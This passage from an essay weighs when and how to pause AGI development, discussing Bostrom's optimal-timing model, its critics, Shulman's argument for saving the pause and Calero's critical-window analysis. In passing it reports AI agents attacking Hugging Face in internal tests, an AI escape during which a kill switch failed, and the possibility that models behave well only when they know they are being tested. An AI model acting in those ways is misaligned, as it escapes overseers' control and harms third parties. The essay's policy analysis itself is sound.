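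Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and then taking care over using it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." If developers with these rates and a starting risk of 20% could build AGI immediately, the best plan in his model would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch four years earlier than if they had built AGI on schedule and paused for 3.6 months. But the risk at launch would be 10.5% instead of 8.2%, so someone who wanted only to avoid catastrophe would choose the slower plan.

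The advice depends on the burst of progress in phase 2a, which nobody has observed. The 2026 trials of AI researchers make some speed-up plausible, at least for problems agents can score. But stronger models are becoming harder to monitor, so the finished system could be harder to study than Bostrom assumes.

He also assumes that all the danger from AGI comes at launch, so a system that developers have built but not released adds no risk. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, and most of them ran on a model that the company never meant to release. At the rates in the table, the 3.6-month pause would still lower total risk as long as the unreleased system had less than about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe during the pause. For the following year, the limit is about 6%, so a late pause needs very good containment.

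In another version, developers test the system as they go and launch sooner if it passes. With the same rates and an unknown starting risk, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. These results depend on the assumption that a model cannot behave well just because it knows it is being tested.

### If future generations count

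In the simple model, each further year of research lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe a little more. If that chance is all that matters, it is always better to wait, so there is no best launch date.

Other threats to humanity limit how long it is worth waiting to launch. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) weighs those threats against the danger of launching. Bostrom summarizes Binder's rule as launching once waiting improves the odds of a safe launch no faster than other dangers reduce the odds of survival. Carlsmith puts the risk of existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1% a year. With that figure, in the example where a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, the rule gives a wait of about 38 years, until the risk is just under 1%. If the other dangers were 0.7% a year, the wait would be about 20 years and the risk at launch about 6%.

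Even a little concern for future people lengthens the optimal delay in Bostrom's model. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader reran the simple model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the optimal delay grew from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. Those people would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

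Another reader noticed that in Bostrom's model, a 50% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of half of humanity. In the second case, the survivors could have children and rebuild. The model leaves out this difference, the main reason many people consider extinction uniquely bad.

### Other replies to Bostrom

Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that people alive today want things other than long and pleasant lives. They may want their children to thrive, want the world to continue, or want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for relatives can support either side, since people also want their aging parents to live. He considers his criterion only one part of a fuller ethical view, but thinks it is worth studying.

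The commenter habryka thought the paper gave that criterion far too much weight. Bostrom answered that governments do much more for living citizens than for people who might be born in the distant future. That is true, but habryka pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The reader's rerun supports habryka, because a small sacrifice for future people was enough to turn most of the short waits into long ones.

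The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom does not discuss consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself, but Häggström fears that policymakers will use it to justify rushing.

Several readers asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom agrees that waiting would do less harm if ordinary medicine greatly reduced deaths. In one of his scenarios with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates fall to 1 in 1,400 before the launch. It grows to about 15 years if people also discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%. He does not estimate how likely such a medical advance is.

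### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some are familiar from the 2023 debate, including overhang and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. Others concern politics:

- A pause comes too early and seems pointless, so people are less willing to pause later.
- Warnings go unheeded, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave them lose credibility.
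- An exemption for national security moves AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight.
- The pause causes a recession, and countries and groups fight harder over what is left.
- The campaign becomes extreme or violent, which makes careful policy impossible.

He also describes how a pause could last forever without anyone choosing that. On each planned launch date, the people in charge might decide to wait a little longer. Competition would normally prevent this, but an international body with wide discretion could keep postponing.

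One reader replied that many of these dangers are cases of a failed pause, and that a successful one would avoid them. That is largely right, but any attempt at a pause could fail. In the earlier formula, these dangers raise R_F, the risk if the attempt fails.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on a pause just as AGI becomes possible, partly because such a pause is unlikely to become permanent. A three-month lead would cover most of phase 2a but none of the year after it. If the United States and China were equally advanced, he suggests that both could suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centers were idle.

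### Whether willingness to pause runs out

People often credit Shulman with arguing that society has a limited willingness to pause and should save it for later. He made most of this argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that whatever willingness exists would be "much more impactful later on" and that an early voluntary pause might use up the chance of a later one.

Shulman thinks a pause would be worth most once AI can automate AI research. He expects progress to become extremely fast then, so having two years instead of two months for safety work could make an enormous difference. Clear evidence of AI's power would also create more political support for a pause. If only the most worried companies or countries paused earlier, they would lose influence to the least worried and, in a closer race, have less time to spare at the dangerous stage.

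For these reasons, he did not support the 2023 letter, although he supported the later statement on extinction risk. But he said he might think differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers. He also favored measures that keep a later pause possible, such as requiring companies to tell the government when they train powerful models.

The events of 2026 are weak evidence against the idea that willingness to pause runs out. More than 1,200 AI company employees asked for the tools needed to slow down even though the 2023 letter had failed, and OpenAI paused again about a month after announcing its first halt. But the letter never produced a pause and OpenAI's halts were short, so neither shows how people would react after a long, costly pause.

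### Time in the critical range

Calero (2026) argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that what matters is how long AI spends in a critical window of capability. In this window, AI is still below the dangerous level but close enough to it for preparation to be most useful. A short pause before the window delays its start but does not make it longer.

Suppose capability is at 30 on an invented scale and rises 10 points a year, and the critical window runs from 50 to 60.

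| Policy | Months until the window begins | Months inside it |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 24 | 12 |
| Six-month pause at 30, then normal speed | 30 | 12 |
| Six-month pause at 45, then 1.5 times normal speed | 28 | 8 |
| Six-month pause at 55, then 1.5 times normal speed | 24 | 16 |
| Half speed from 45 to 60 | 30 | 24 |

The third row shows how a badly timed pause could do harm. Overhang speeds up progress just as AI enters the window, so researchers have four months less in the window than if nobody had paused. The pause at 55 helps, but someone would have to recognize the right moment. Slowing down before the window and staying slow throughout adds the most time and requires less precise timing.

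Calero would therefore use limits that officials can tighten or loosen: a cap on research compute, a tax on research compute below the cap, and a separate limit on the size of training runs. But Calero is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable, and warns that time in the window is also dangerous because thieves have longer to steal powerful models. The extra months are worth having only if people use them well.

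### The case for starting early

Calero's argument is much stronger against a short early pause than against an early slowdown that continues. Nobody knows when the critical window is, and people may not recognize it while they are in it. Anthropic has already struggled to tell whether its models had crossed its danger thresholds, and OpenAI missed signs of its agents' misconduct for ten weeks. If AI research speeds up sharply, a government that waits for clear proof could miss most of the window.

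Starting too early also does harm, but it may do less than starting too late. In Bostrom's example, skipping the first 3.6 months of the late pause raises the risk of catastrophe by about nine percentage points. A year's delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.75% of people now alive. Even someone who cared only about people now alive should accept an extra year of delay if it cut the chance of missing those months by more than about eight percentage points. The delay might also reduce the risk directly, which would strengthen the case for it.

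Calero's measure also leaves out preparation that does not need more capable models, such as training inspectors and building verification equipment. Without an extra year before the critical window, that equipment might not be ready in time for a late pause.

Institutions also need practice. OpenAI's kill switch failed during the escape in September 2026. It was much better to find the fault then than with a model capable of a takeover. A government that had never stopped a training run would probably find similar faults in its own procedures.

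An early slowdown could make a later one easier in other ways too. Auditors would already have records of companies' chips, and companies would have adjusted to the limits. If the slowdown also restrained chip production, there would be fewer chips to track and less overhang. An early slowdown works best if the rules bind every frontier lab, because a voluntary slowdown by the most careful lab could have the effect Shulman fears.

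Shulman argued against a pause in 2023, when AI did far less AI research than it does now. He wanted to save the effort for the period when AI takes over that research. The AI Futures Project forecasts that this period is now close, so his argument for waiting could become an argument for slowing down within the next few years and starting the preparations now.
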